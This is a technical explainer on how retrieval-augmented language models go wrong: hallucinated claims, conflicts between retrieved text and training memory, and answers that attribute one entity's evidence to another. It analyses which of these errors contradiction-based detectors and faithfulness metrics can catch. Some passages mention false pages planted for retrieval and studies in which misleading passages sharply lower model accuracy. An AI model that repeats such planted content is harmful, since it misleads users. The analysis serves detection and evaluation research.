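# Knowledge conflict and knowledge agreement in retrieval-augmented models: which errors contradiction signals catch

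## How a retrieval-augmented model answers, and three ways it can be wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model generates its answer from an input that contains both the question and the documents. The model can then use material that its training data lacked, such as last week's news or a company's internal files, and the user can look up the source. RAG reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Many tools for catching the remaining errors look for a disagreement, for example between the answer and the documents, or between the documents and what the model learned in training. How well these tools work depends on the type of error, and some wrong answers involve no disagreement.

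### From question to citation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name, and their system shows the steps plainly. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, converted every passage $z$ into a vector $d(z)$. Another encoder converted the user's question $x$ into a vector $q(x)$. The search then ranked passages by the dot product of the two vectors, a standard measure of similarity, and the ranking fixed the probability of retrieving each one:

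$$p(z|x) \propto \exp\left(d(z) \cdot q(x)\right)$$

In training, the system kept the five or ten best passages. It joined each of them to the question by putting the two texts end to end, and a language model, the generator, produced an answer $y$ from the result. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages, so that a passage close to the question counted for more:

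$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)$$

Most current systems drop the sum and place all the passages in one input. Search agents run several searches before they answer. The order of the steps is the same.

A passage can get a high search score without being about the same thing as the question. A trial of a similar drug, in the same disease and with the same outcome, shares most of its vocabulary with the trial the user wants, and may well rank near the top. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well vectors capture this distinction. They took 5,000 facts from the public database Wikidata and wrote each one as a paraphrase, as a contradiction, and as a sentence about a different subject. When they plotted the vectors from a small public encoder, all three kinds of sentence fell into one cluster, and a larger encoder separated them only partly.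 A single trained layer on top could separate the three kinds, so the vectors did contain the information, but a search by raw similarity has no such layer.

The last step is to cite sources. *RAGSmith* (2025), a study of how to combine RAG components, describes several ways to do this. The early system GopherCite learned to quote the spans that supported its answer and to abstain when the evidence was too weak. Some newer systems choose the supporting spans first and then write each sentence based on them, while others draft an answer, check every claim against the sources and delete the claims that fail. However, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes, a system can retrieve relevant passages and then cite them for statements they do not support.

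### Two sources for one answer

The generator in this pipeline learned a great deal in training and can state much of that without any documents. Lewis and colleagues called this store the parametric memory, after the model's parameters, and the document index the non-parametric memory. Plainer names for the two are memory and retrieved text. An operator can replace the documents overnight, but changing the memory requires further training.

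A retrieval-augmented model draws on both the retrieved passages and its memory from training, and Lewis and colleagues found evidence of each. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero. Clues in the passages may explain some of those answers, but many probably came from memory. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the passages mattered for the first word of each book title, and then their influence levelled off. Without retrieval, the same generator could complete "The Sun" to *The Sun Also Rises*.

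Ye and colleagues describe a retrieval-augmented model as $p(y|q,c;\theta)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given the question $q$, the retrieved context $c$ and the parameters $\theta$. The output does not show which source the answer came from. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) gives the example of a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris after reading a description of Paris. The answer could have come from the context, the parameters or both. To tell the two sources apart, the researchers wrote contexts that contradict the facts, such as one that puts the tower in Rome. A model that then answers "Rome" must have used the context.

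### Faithful and true

"Rome" is also a false answer. An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the retrieved text supports it, and true if it matches the world. Most of the later argument depends on this distinction. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) keeps the two apart by splitting an answer into small statements and, depending on the metric, checking each against a reference answer or the retrieved passage. Its example is the answer that Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879, which yields separate statements about the country, the city and the year. Only the year matches the reference answer. If the retrieved passage gave Barcelona as his birthplace, however, it would support all three statements.

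Suppose a user asks whether drug X lowers the risk of stroke, and the search returns the report of a clinical trial in which a similar drug, Y, lowered that risk by 24%.

An answer can be faithful to its source without being correct, and the reverse is also true. If the trial was of X after all, but the page misprinted the true figure of 14% as 24%, a model that answered "24%" would be faithful but wrong, while one that answered "14%" from memory would be right but unfaithful. Even an answer that is both faithful and correct may not be enough for the user. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that answers to patients' questions can mislead even when every sentence is literally accurate and comes from a source document.

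### Hallucination

In the original example, the search returned the trial of drug Y. If the model answers, "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 31%," the answer is a hallucination, because the number 31 is in none of the passages. A hallucination is a claim in the answer that the retrieved passages, taken singly or together, do not support. The claim would still be a hallucination if a trial that the search missed did find 31% for drug X.

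Many authors use the word "hallucination" differently, which can easily mislead a reader who moves between papers. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, use it for factually incorrect output. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, distinguish factual hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from contextual ones, which contradict the input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) make much the same distinction under the names factuality and faithfulness. The taxonomy also says that the field's many overlapping schemes make benchmarks hard to compare.

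Papers can also use the same pair of names for different things. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a factual hallucination as a statement that no item of the training data supports. Taken literally, this would count a correct answer copied from a document newer than the training data as a hallucination, even though RAG exists to provide such answers. The same survey defines a faithfulness hallucination as a failure to follow the user's instructions or the constraints in the question. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks what a report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" could mean when usage is this inconsistent. It proposes defining hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in the output, and requiring each benchmark to state its assumptions about what counts as the truth.

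That proposal may be better for the field as a whole, but the narrow sense is more useful for sorting detectors because it depends only on comparing the answer with the retrieved text. So "hallucination" here means a claim that the retrieved text doesn't support, whether or not the claim is true. Oddly, this means that a model hallucinates if it ignores the doctored text and says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

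### Context-memory conflict

Now suppose the search works and returns a trial of drug X itself, in which X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%. The model's training data, however, contained an older trial that found no effect, and without documents the model answers that X does nothing for stroke. This is a context-memory conflict, which means that the retrieved text and the model's memory contain incompatible answers to the same question. A conflict requires an answer in both, so there is none if the model learned nothing about drug X in training.

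Xu and colleagues distinguish this from conflict among the passages and from conflict within the model's memory, where the model answers the same question differently when the user rephrases it. Later papers, including *Task Matters* (2025) and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), use the same three categories.

A conflict is defined as a relation between two sources, regardless of the model's answer. It exists before the model answers, and the model may resolve it correctly. In an example from Liu and Roth, a user asks who runs Amazon Web Services. The retrieved text names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024, but the model's memory holds the name of Andy Jassy. A model that answers "Matt Garman" has resolved the conflict correctly.

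A conflict also doesn't show which side to trust. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two main causes. One is that the world changes after training ends, in which case the retrieved text is usually right. The other is misinformation, including false pages planted for the search to find, in which case the model's memory is the better guide. The model should report the 24% for drug X if it comes from a new trial but not if it comes from a fake page, and the conflict looks the same from inside the system in both cases.

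Whether a passage causes a conflict also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues warn that anyone who tests a model on a set of conflicts must first select the items that contradict that model's memory, because different models may have learned different things. The passage about drug X conflicts with the memory of a model trained before the new trial came out, but not with that of a model trained on it.

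### Wrong-entity answer

The last case uses the original search result, a passage about drug Y. The question is about drug X, and the model answers, "Yes, drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%." The trial is real and the figure is accurate, but both are for drug Y. In a wrong-entity answer like this one, the model presents retrieved evidence about one entity as evidence about another.

The two entities must be different things, not one thing under two names. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026), a project that extracts biomedical facts from papers, has a grading rubric that handles this well. It checks separately whether the source supports the extracted text and whether the claim is about the named molecule. A recognised synonym passes the second check, so evidence about acetylsalicylic acid counts as evidence about aspirin. A wrong-entity answer corresponds to passing the first check and failing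 the second.

The mistake is attributing Y's result to X. A good answer from the same passage would be "The search found no trial of drug X; the similar drug Y lowered the risk of stroke by 24%." *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examined this error in clinical RAG and found it in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs put to a deployed system. The paper calls the error "deceptive grounding", though it does not require an intent to deceive. The paper reports that such a response can show no hallucinations, near-perfect faithfulness and real citations, and still present one drug's results as another's.

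A question specifies more than an entity, and a true document can fail to match it on any of those details. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making small changes to benchmark questions that altered their answers, adding true documents that answered the changed questions, and then giving search agents the original questions. In the paper's example, a user asks for the official winner of the Best Picture award, and the agent finds an accurate text about the film that the presenters announced first and answers with that title. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 pairings of model and benchmark. In one pairing it rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, so true evidence about a similar question can also help a model that uses it as a clue.

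### Where the cases overlap

These problems can overlap. Suppose the search returns one passage in which drug X lowered strokes by 10% and another in which drug Y lowered them by 24%, but according to the model's memory, X has no effect. This is a context-memory conflict over X. If the model then answers that X lowered strokes by 24%, it also gives a wrong-entity answer. If it instead answers from memory that X has no effect, the retrieved text does not support its claim, so a badly resolved conflict can end in a hallucination. A wrong-entity answer can also include an invented detail, such as a number of patients that appears in no passage.

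The boundary between a hallucination and a wrong-entity answer depends partly on wording. Read strictly, "drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%" is also a hallucination, because the passage about Y does not support it. But the model might instead answer, "Yes. In a clinical trial, treatment lowered the risk of stroke by 24%." The passage supports the sentence about the trial, and the false part, that the treatment was drug X, comes from the question. A strict enough reader would catch the first version from the passage alone, but would also need to look at the question to catch the second.

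In their simplest forms, with no overlap, the cases differ as follows.

| Case | Retrieved text | Memory | Answer | What disagrees with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Y lowered stroke risk by 24% | Silent on X | "X lowered it by 31%" | The answer with the retrieved text, which does not contain the figure |
| Context-memory conflict | X lowered stroke risk by 24% | X has no effect | Either one, and it may be right | The retrieved text with memory |
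| Wrong-entity answer | Y lowered stroke risk by 24% | Silent on X | "X lowered it by 24%" | No figures disagree; the drug in the question is not the drug in the passage |

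## Which errors leave a disagreement to detect

A contradiction signal is any measurement that flags an answer because two texts, two answers or two internal states disagree. It can catch an error only if the error comes with a disagreement, and simple counting shows which errors do.

For one question, let $a$ be the model's answer, $c$ the answer a reader would take from the retrieved text, $m$ the answer in the model's memory, and $t$ the truth about the entity in the question. A detector can use $a$, $c$ and $m$, but not $t$. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) sets up the problem in nearly the same way and allows either source to have no answer. Suppose for now that both sources have an answer, and that any two answers are either the same or different ("24%" and "about a quarter" count as the same).

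The definition of $c$ needs some care because its value depends on how closely the passage is read. Suppose again that the question is about drug X, and the passage reports that drug Y lowered the risk of stroke by 24%. A reader who assumes that the passage is about X takes "24%" from it, and $c$ then equals the wrong-entity answer. A reader who notices the name finds no answer about X. A detector that compares only the figures misses the difference in names, as the first reader does.

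### Fifteen arrangements

The three visible answers can form five patterns. All three can be the same, one can differ from the other two (three patterns), or all three can differ. In each pattern, the truth $t$ can match any one of the distinct answers or none. That gives two possibilities if all three answers are the same, three for each pattern with one odd answer, and four if all three differ, so there are $2+3+3+3+4=15$ arrangements.

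| Visible pattern | The answer is right if | The answer is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| $a = c = m$ | $t = a$ | $t$ matches nothing |
| $a = c$, $m$ differs | $t = a$ | $t = m$, or $t$ matches nothing |
| $a = m$, $c$ differs | $t = a$ | $t = c$, or $t$ matches nothing |
| $c = m$, $a$ differs | $t = a$ | $t = c = m$, or $t$ matches nothing |
| All three differ | $t = a$ | $t = c$, or $t = m$, or $t$ matches nothing |

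Each of the five patterns contains one right arrangement, so ten of the fifteen arrangements are wrong. Nine of those ten contain a disagreement.

In May 2024, for example, a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce. Pham and Tran trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread, and say the model repeated the retrieved text even though it had learned the correct information in training. Researchers can also create this kind of conflict deliberately. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of the questions in the NQ-Swap test without documents. With misleading passages in the input, its accuracy dropped to 42.0%, even though the prompt advised it to be sceptical of them.

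A model can also follow its memory when the retrieved text is right, for example by naming Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services when the passage names Matt Garman. It can also misstate a figure on which its memory and the passage agree.

An error leaves no disagreement to detect only when $a = c = m$ and all three are wrong. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, with a retrieved page that repeats this common misconception. If the model also learned the misconception in training and answers "yes", all three answers agree, just as they do when a correct answer is well supported. The retrieved text and the model's memory can easily share a mistake, since both may come from the same web pages.

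These counts assume the detector makes all three comparisons. Each comparison alone misses three of the ten wrong arrangements. For example, comparing the answer with the text misses the advice about glue, and comparing the text with memory misses the garbled figure.

Extra comparisons don't remove the silent error. If the detector also gets a second answer from the model, or a second passage, there are four visible items and 52 possible patterns of agreement among them and the truth. The original answer is wrong in 37 of these, and in exactly one of the 37 all four items agree. A second answer can fail to expose the error because the model may repeat its mistake.

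### Right answers with a disagreement

Four of the five arrangements in which the answer is right also contain a disagreement. When a model answers "Matt Garman" from the new passage, its answer matches the text but not its memory. The same was true of the model that recommended glue, so a detector that flags this pattern flags both the right answer and the wrong one.

A fixed rule for choosing between the sources gets one of the two cases wrong. The system in *ConflictRAG* (2026) asks the model the question with and without documents and defers to the documents if the two answers disagree. This rule gives the right answer in the Amazon Web Services case but the wrong one in the pizza case.

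A finer measurement of the disagreement may not help either. Pham and Tran write the choice between text and memory as a Bayesian decision. For questions on which the two conflict, with $E$ as the evidence available to the detector,

$$\log \frac{P(c=t \mid E)}{P(m=t \mid E)} = \log \frac{P(c=t)}{P(m=t)} + \log \frac{P(E \mid c=t)}{P(E \mid m=t)}$$

The first term on the right is how often each source is correct in such conflicts in general. The second is what the evidence adds in this case. If $E$ is only the size of the disagreement, and disagreements are equally large whichever source is correct, the second term is zero.

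The test used questions with both a correct and a falsified set of retrieved facts. It measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric distance between the model's next-word probabilities with the text and without it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence averaged 0.069 higher for the falsified version of a question than for the correct one. But among the falsified versions, it averaged 0.375 when the model knew the right answer on its own and 0.367 when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. Nor could a model's memory reliably settle a conflict in general. Without documents, the other model tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%.

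### Arrangements are not frequencies

The figure "nine of ten" gives every arrangement equal weight, so it is not a detection rate of 90%. In practice, one arrangement may account for most errors while another almost never occurs. A correct answer that matches neither source, for example, must be rare.

How common each arrangement is depends on the model, the documents and the prompt, and it can vary widely even with the same facts and the same false sentences. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave models a single sentence with a false answer, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer 97.6% to 99.1% of the time. When the models committed to an answer of their own before seeing the sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In a further test that told five models to use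 their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% to 71%.

### When a source is silent

Often one source has no answer. If that source is memory, the detector can compare only $a$ and $c$, and the fifteen arrangements reduce to five, two right and three wrong. In one of the three wrong arrangements, there is no disagreement to detect because the answer matches the text, and the text is false or concerns something else.

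When the model remembers an answer, there are three cases in which its output can match the retrieved text and be wrong. Memory contradicts the text in two of them, because it holds either the truth or a different falsehood. In the third, it holds the same falsehood, so there is no contradiction to detect. If the model remembers no answer, every error that matches the text goes undetected, including the wrong-entity answer about drug X if the model learned nothing about X.

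However, a model can sometimes draw on its memory to answer questions about new subjects. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) asked a model about newly named drugs without giving it any documents. The model identified the disease that pivekimab sunirine treats in only one of twelve attempts, but it succeeded about 83% of the time for tividenofusp alfa and about 50% for navepegritide, apparently by inferring the disease from the drug's name. Such guesses give a detector something to compare with an answer, which helps it catch errors, but wrong guesses also cause false alarms when they disagree with a correct answer.

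The text may also contain nothing relevant to the answer, and the result then depends largely on how the detector treats missing evidence. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored answers to 250 biomedical questions for faithfulness. With retrieved passages, the average score was between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on the search method. Without passages, it rose to 0.978 because the metric looked for contradictions and there was nothing to contradict. The model's instructions to report insufficient evidence may also have raised the score. However, the answers became much less relevant to the question, with relevance scores falling from at least 0.658 to 0.287.

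*Faithful by Design* (2026) found a similar gap in summaries of clinical trials. Its metrics used natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. These metrics could not reliably detect unsupported claims, the most common failure in the study.

Flagging every claim that the text does not support, rather than only those it contradicts, can catch more errors, but it can also flag many true claims. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had four small models write long answers and labelled each claim. Between 89% and 91% of the claims were true, but the retrieved passages supported only 35% to 45%. For Llama 3B, 91.0% of claims were true and 62.6% were unsupported, so at least 53.6% were true but unsupported.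 Fewer than 5% of the claims in the data contradicted the passages. The prompt had asked for an equal mix of retrieved material and the model's own knowledge, so these shares are not typical of ordinary use, but they show that flagging unsupported claims can flag far more than flagging contradicted ones.

### The limit on recall

Recall is the share of errors that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are errors. Let $D$ be the set of answers with a disagreement and $F$ the set that the detector flags. If the detector flags only on a disagreement, $F$ lies inside $D$, and so

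$$\text{recall} = P(F \mid \text{wrong}) \le P(D \mid \text{wrong})$$

Even a detector that finds every disagreement will miss the errors that come without one, so its recall cannot exceed the share of errors that come with a disagreement. A detector that misses some disagreements has lower recall.

As an invented example, suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the detector flags every disagreement. Disagreements accompany 65 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. In a second case, only 20 of the 100 wrong answers show a disagreement, as may happen on subjects that are new to the model, and everything else is the same.

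| | 65 of 100 errors show a disagreement | 20 of 100 errors show a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 155 | 110 |
| Recall | 65% | 20% |
| Precision | 42% | 18% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 35 of 845 (4.1%) | 80 of 890 (9.0%) |

Before any checking, 10% of the answers were wrong. In the first case, the error rate among unflagged answers is less than half that. In the second, the rate barely changes, so the absence of a flag provides almost no reassurance.

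AUROC, a common summary score for detectors, is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5. The same detector would have an AUROC of 0.775 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. A score from a benchmark full of planted contradictions is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a deployment where most errors are silent.

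Judging the disagreements better improves precision but cannot raise the limit on recall. If the detector in the first case could recognise and drop all 90 false alarms, precision would reach 100% but recall would still be 65%. To reach 90% recall, it would have to find another 25 errors among the 845 answers without a disagreement. If it chose at random, it would have to flag about 604 more answers, and a human reviewer would have to check roughly three quarters of the original thousand.

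Chen and colleagues describe a working system with this structure. One version of their method scores how strongly the retrieved text contradicts the model's own answer. If the score passes a threshold, the model goes through a longer procedure that isolates the disputed premise and resolves the conflict. All other questions get an ordinary retrieval-augmented answer. This saves computation, but the longer procedure never runs when the retrieved text and the model's memory contain the same error, or when the text is wrong about something the model has no memory of.

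The detector must also measure the model's memory accurately. In Chen and colleagues' full procedure, the model gives its own answer after the retrieved text is already in the prompt, so the text may influence that answer. Pham and Tran found that this influence can be strong. On questions that Qwen and Llama could answer correctly alone, they were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time when the prompt contained false text, even though it allowed them to use their own knowledge. If a model copies the text when it is supposed to answer from memory, the detector misses a real disagreement, and recall drops further below the limit.

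The limit does not apply to detectors that use other information, such as an outside database or a check that the passage and the question are about the same drug.

### Grounded but false, true but ungrounded

Comparing an answer with the retrieved text tests whether the answer is grounded. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves that this is logically independent of whether it is true. The proof represents a response $r$ by the set of its claims, $K(r)$. It starts from a body of evidence $E$, such as the retrieved documents, and forms $E^*$, the set of everything that follows from the evidence by permitted steps of reasoning. The response is grounded if

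$$K(r) \subseteq E^*$$

This condition depends only on the response and the evidence, not on whether the claims are true. A machine can decide whether the response is grounded if the response contains finitely many claims and a procedure exists that decides whether any given claim is in $E^*$. The second requirement is demanding, since Karpowicz also shows that a checker that can decide every possible claim must, in effect, have access to everything the evidence entails.

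One ungrounded truth and one grounded falsehood are enough to prove that groundedness and truth are independent, and Karpowicz gives an example of each. In the first, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the search returns documents about the country's population and largest cities but not its government. The model answers "Canberra" from memory, which is correct but ungrounded. In the second, a retrieved document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest gives a grounded but false answer, because water boils there at about 70°C.

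In the notation above, the Canberra answer has $a = m = t$ with $c$ empty, and a strict groundedness check flags it. The Everest answer has $a = c$ with $t$ different, and the same check passes it. A conflict between text and memory can still reveal the Everest error if the model learned that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains. If it learned only the familiar 100°C, its memory agrees with the text and there is no conflict to detect.

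Karpowicz also argues that in the worst case no signal internal to the model can guarantee that an answer is true. Two situations can have the same answer, text and model state but different facts, so any measurement of the answer, text and model state must give the same result in both. Karpowicz accepts that internal signals can still predict errors on average.

Fadeeva and colleagues build the separation of groundedness from truth into their detector. They split the probability that a claim is true according to whether the text supports it:

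$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

A check against the text estimates only $P(\text{faithful})$. One experiment tested how much this matters when the text is wrong. GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as altered dates and names, and each signal was scored on how well it picked out Llama 3B's false answers, where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is ideal. A model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored −0.03. The probability that Llama gave the same answer without the passages scored 0.41, and the combined detector scored 0.48.

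## Comparing the answer with the retrieved text

The most direct contradiction signal comes from comparing the answer with the passages in the model's input. Most tools do this claim by claim, because a long answer usually contains both supported and unsupported statements. The results depend heavily on what counts as an error.

### How a claim-level checker works

The checker first splits the answer into claims, short statements that can be right or wrong separately. "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 31% compared with placebo" contains three: the drug lowered the risk, the reduction was 31%, and the comparison was with placebo. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) warns that if the splitter drops a claim, it cannot be checked in later steps. Splitting an input that is already a single claim seems to matter little. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used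 GPT-4.1 to break claims from 12 datasets into smaller facts, and the average scores of ten detectors changed by at most half a point.

The checker then compares each claim with the retrieved passages. The simplest method compares the claim with each passage separately and keeps the best match, but this fails when the evidence for one claim is spread across several passages. For 99.2% of the biomedical questions in the dataset that Bal and Puhan used, no single passage contained the full answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker that first compares each claim with short, overlapping chunks of the text, then uses the result to guide a comparison with the whole text.

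The next step is to score each pair. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). NLI usually assumes that both texts are about the same thing. Many tools instead use a judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether the passages support the claim. Information from the judge's training can affect its verdict.

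Finally, the checker combines the scores. Let the claims be $k_1, \dots, k_n$, and let $p_E(z_j, k_i)$ and $p_C(z_j, k_i)$ be the probabilities that passage $z_j$ entails or contradicts claim $k_i$. One possible score is the share of claims that at least one passage supports:

$$S_{\text{supported}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j p_E(z_j, k_i) > 0.5\right]$$

Another is the share of claims that no passage contradicts:

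$$S_{\text{uncontradicted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j p_C(z_j, k_i) \le 0.5\right]$$

Suppose the search returns one passage, which reports that drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24% compared with placebo. The model answers that X lowered the risk by 31% compared with placebo, in a trial of 8,000 patients. An NLI model might produce these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

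| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X lowered the risk of stroke | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The comparison was with placebo | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The reduction was 31% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| The trial had 8,000 patients | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The passage supports two of the four claims and contradicts one, so $S_{\text{supported}}$ is 0.50 and $S_{\text{uncontradicted}}$ is 0.75. The scores differ because the answer includes an invented number of patients, which the passage neither supports nor contradicts. If the model had copied the 24% correctly, $S_{\text{uncontradicted}}$ would be 1.00 even though the invented number would still be in the answer.

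Suppose the question is about drug X but the passage is about drug Y, and the model answers, "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%." A checker that distinguishes the two names will label the claim neutral, so this wrong-entity answer scores 0 for support but 1.00 for lack of contradiction. If the model instead writes, "In a clinical trial, treatment lowered the risk of stroke by 24%," the passage supports the sentence and both scores are 1.00. The error can then be detected only by comparing the passage with the question, and some checkers, such as FaithLens, take only a document and a claim as input.

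An average can also hide a single serious error. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* gives the example of a claim that a patient with a kidney function of 22 mL/min is within the permitted range for the blood thinner apixaban, when the drug's label requires at least 25. An answer containing this claim and 19 well-supported ones would still have a support score of 95%. The paper proposes measuring contradicted claims separately and rejecting the answer if there are too many.

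A stricter alternative is to flag the whole answer if any claim in it is flagged, but false alarms then add up. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a verifier on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated text. The verifier flagged 27% of the claims that the annotators had left unmarked (1,549 of 5,715). At that rate, an answer with five sound claims would get at least one false flag 79% of the time if the mistakes were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult answers, and the study could match claims to the marked text only approximately.

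### Contradicted or merely unsupported

The choice between the two scores matters more than any other setting, and popular tools use the name "faithfulness" for different ones. DeepEval, a library for testing language-model systems, counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved text. Ragas, another library, counts a claim only if a reader could infer it from the text, according to its documentation page *Faithfulness*. Both tools divide by the total number of claims, so a reader can't tell from a reported faithfulness of 0.95 which rule produced it.

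Researchers can make this mistake too. Bal and Puhan define faithfulness as the text supporting every claim, but they measured it with DeepEval, and the answers they generated without any retrieved text scored highest. DeepEval's developer, Confident AI, documents an optional setting that penalises ambiguous claims, which presumably brings the metric closer to their stricter definition.

The looser rule, which flags only contradictions, catches distortions of the source much better than additions to it. It misses most invented details because texts rarely rule out what they don't mention. A model that misquotes the number of patients in a trial report contradicts the report, but if the report omits the number, the model can supply any number without contradicting it.

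Measuring entailment may not solve this in practice. In *Faithful by Design*, three language models wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. A small NLI model compared every sentence with the trial record, and the study averaged the entailment probabilities over each summary. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the worst average rating, 1.55. The average entailment gave essentially no information about the ratings for unsupported claims (correlation −0.058, p = 0.686).

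With only 51 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.33 to 0.22, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible. The same entailment score did correlate modestly with the overall human rating (0.304).

*Faithful by Design* attributes the failure to plausible inventions getting normal entailment scores because nothing in the record contradicts them. This is doubtful because a working NLI model should label such sentences neutral and give them low entailment. Average entailment was only 0.16 to 0.25 for the three language models, so the classifier may have given low scores to many sound sentences too. The premise was a whole trial record, far longer than the sentence pairs on which NLI models usually train. Averaging over a summary also dilutes the effect of one invented sentence. A better classifier, with separate scores for each claim,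 might improve the results on the same summaries.

### How the definition of an error changes the score

The definition of an error also affects how good a detector looks. To test a detector, researchers need answers with labels that mark each one as right or wrong, and they often produce these labels automatically. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied two definitions that such labels can follow. For an answer $a$ and a reference text $R$, the first counts an error if the reference fails to support any one of the claims $k$ in the answer:

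$$y_{\text{faith}}(a, R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists k : R \not\models k\right]$$

The second requires a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false:

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a, R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists k : R \models \neg k \,\lor\, (\text{specific}(k) \land \neg\text{true}(k))\right]$$

A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is an error under the first definition but acceptable under the second.

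The researchers collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 general-knowledge questions. An annotator checked the answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where necessary, and found errors in 401 of them. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well with the first. Several language models then labelled the same 900 answers twice, once when prompted to judge whether the reference supported the answer and once when prompted to judge whether the answer was factually correct. An NLI model also labelled them, and an answer counted as an error if its entailment probability was below 0.5.

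| Source of the labels | Accepted answers labelled as errors (of 499) | Errors missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompt about support | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt about correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt about support | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt about correctness | 54 | 58 |
| NLI model | 468 | 6 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the answers that the annotator had accepted. Changing the prompt removed most of these disagreements. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less, apparently because it applied the first prompt more leniently. Valjakka and colleagues also tested deleting the extra details from answers, and the false-positive rate under the prompt about support fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

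The effect is probably smaller in retrieval-augmented generation. The references in this study were short answers, often just a name, so almost any added detail went beyond them. Retrieved passages are longer and support more of what an answer says. Valjakka and colleagues also accept that support from the text is often the right target when a system is supposed to answer from documents. They tested ways of producing labels, not the detectors that researchers would later score with those labels.

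In the long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues had Llama 3B write, 62.6% of the claims were unsupported, but only 9.0% were false. A detector that flagged exactly the unsupported claims would be perfect if every unsupported claim counted as an error, but at most 14% of its flags would be correct if only false claims counted.

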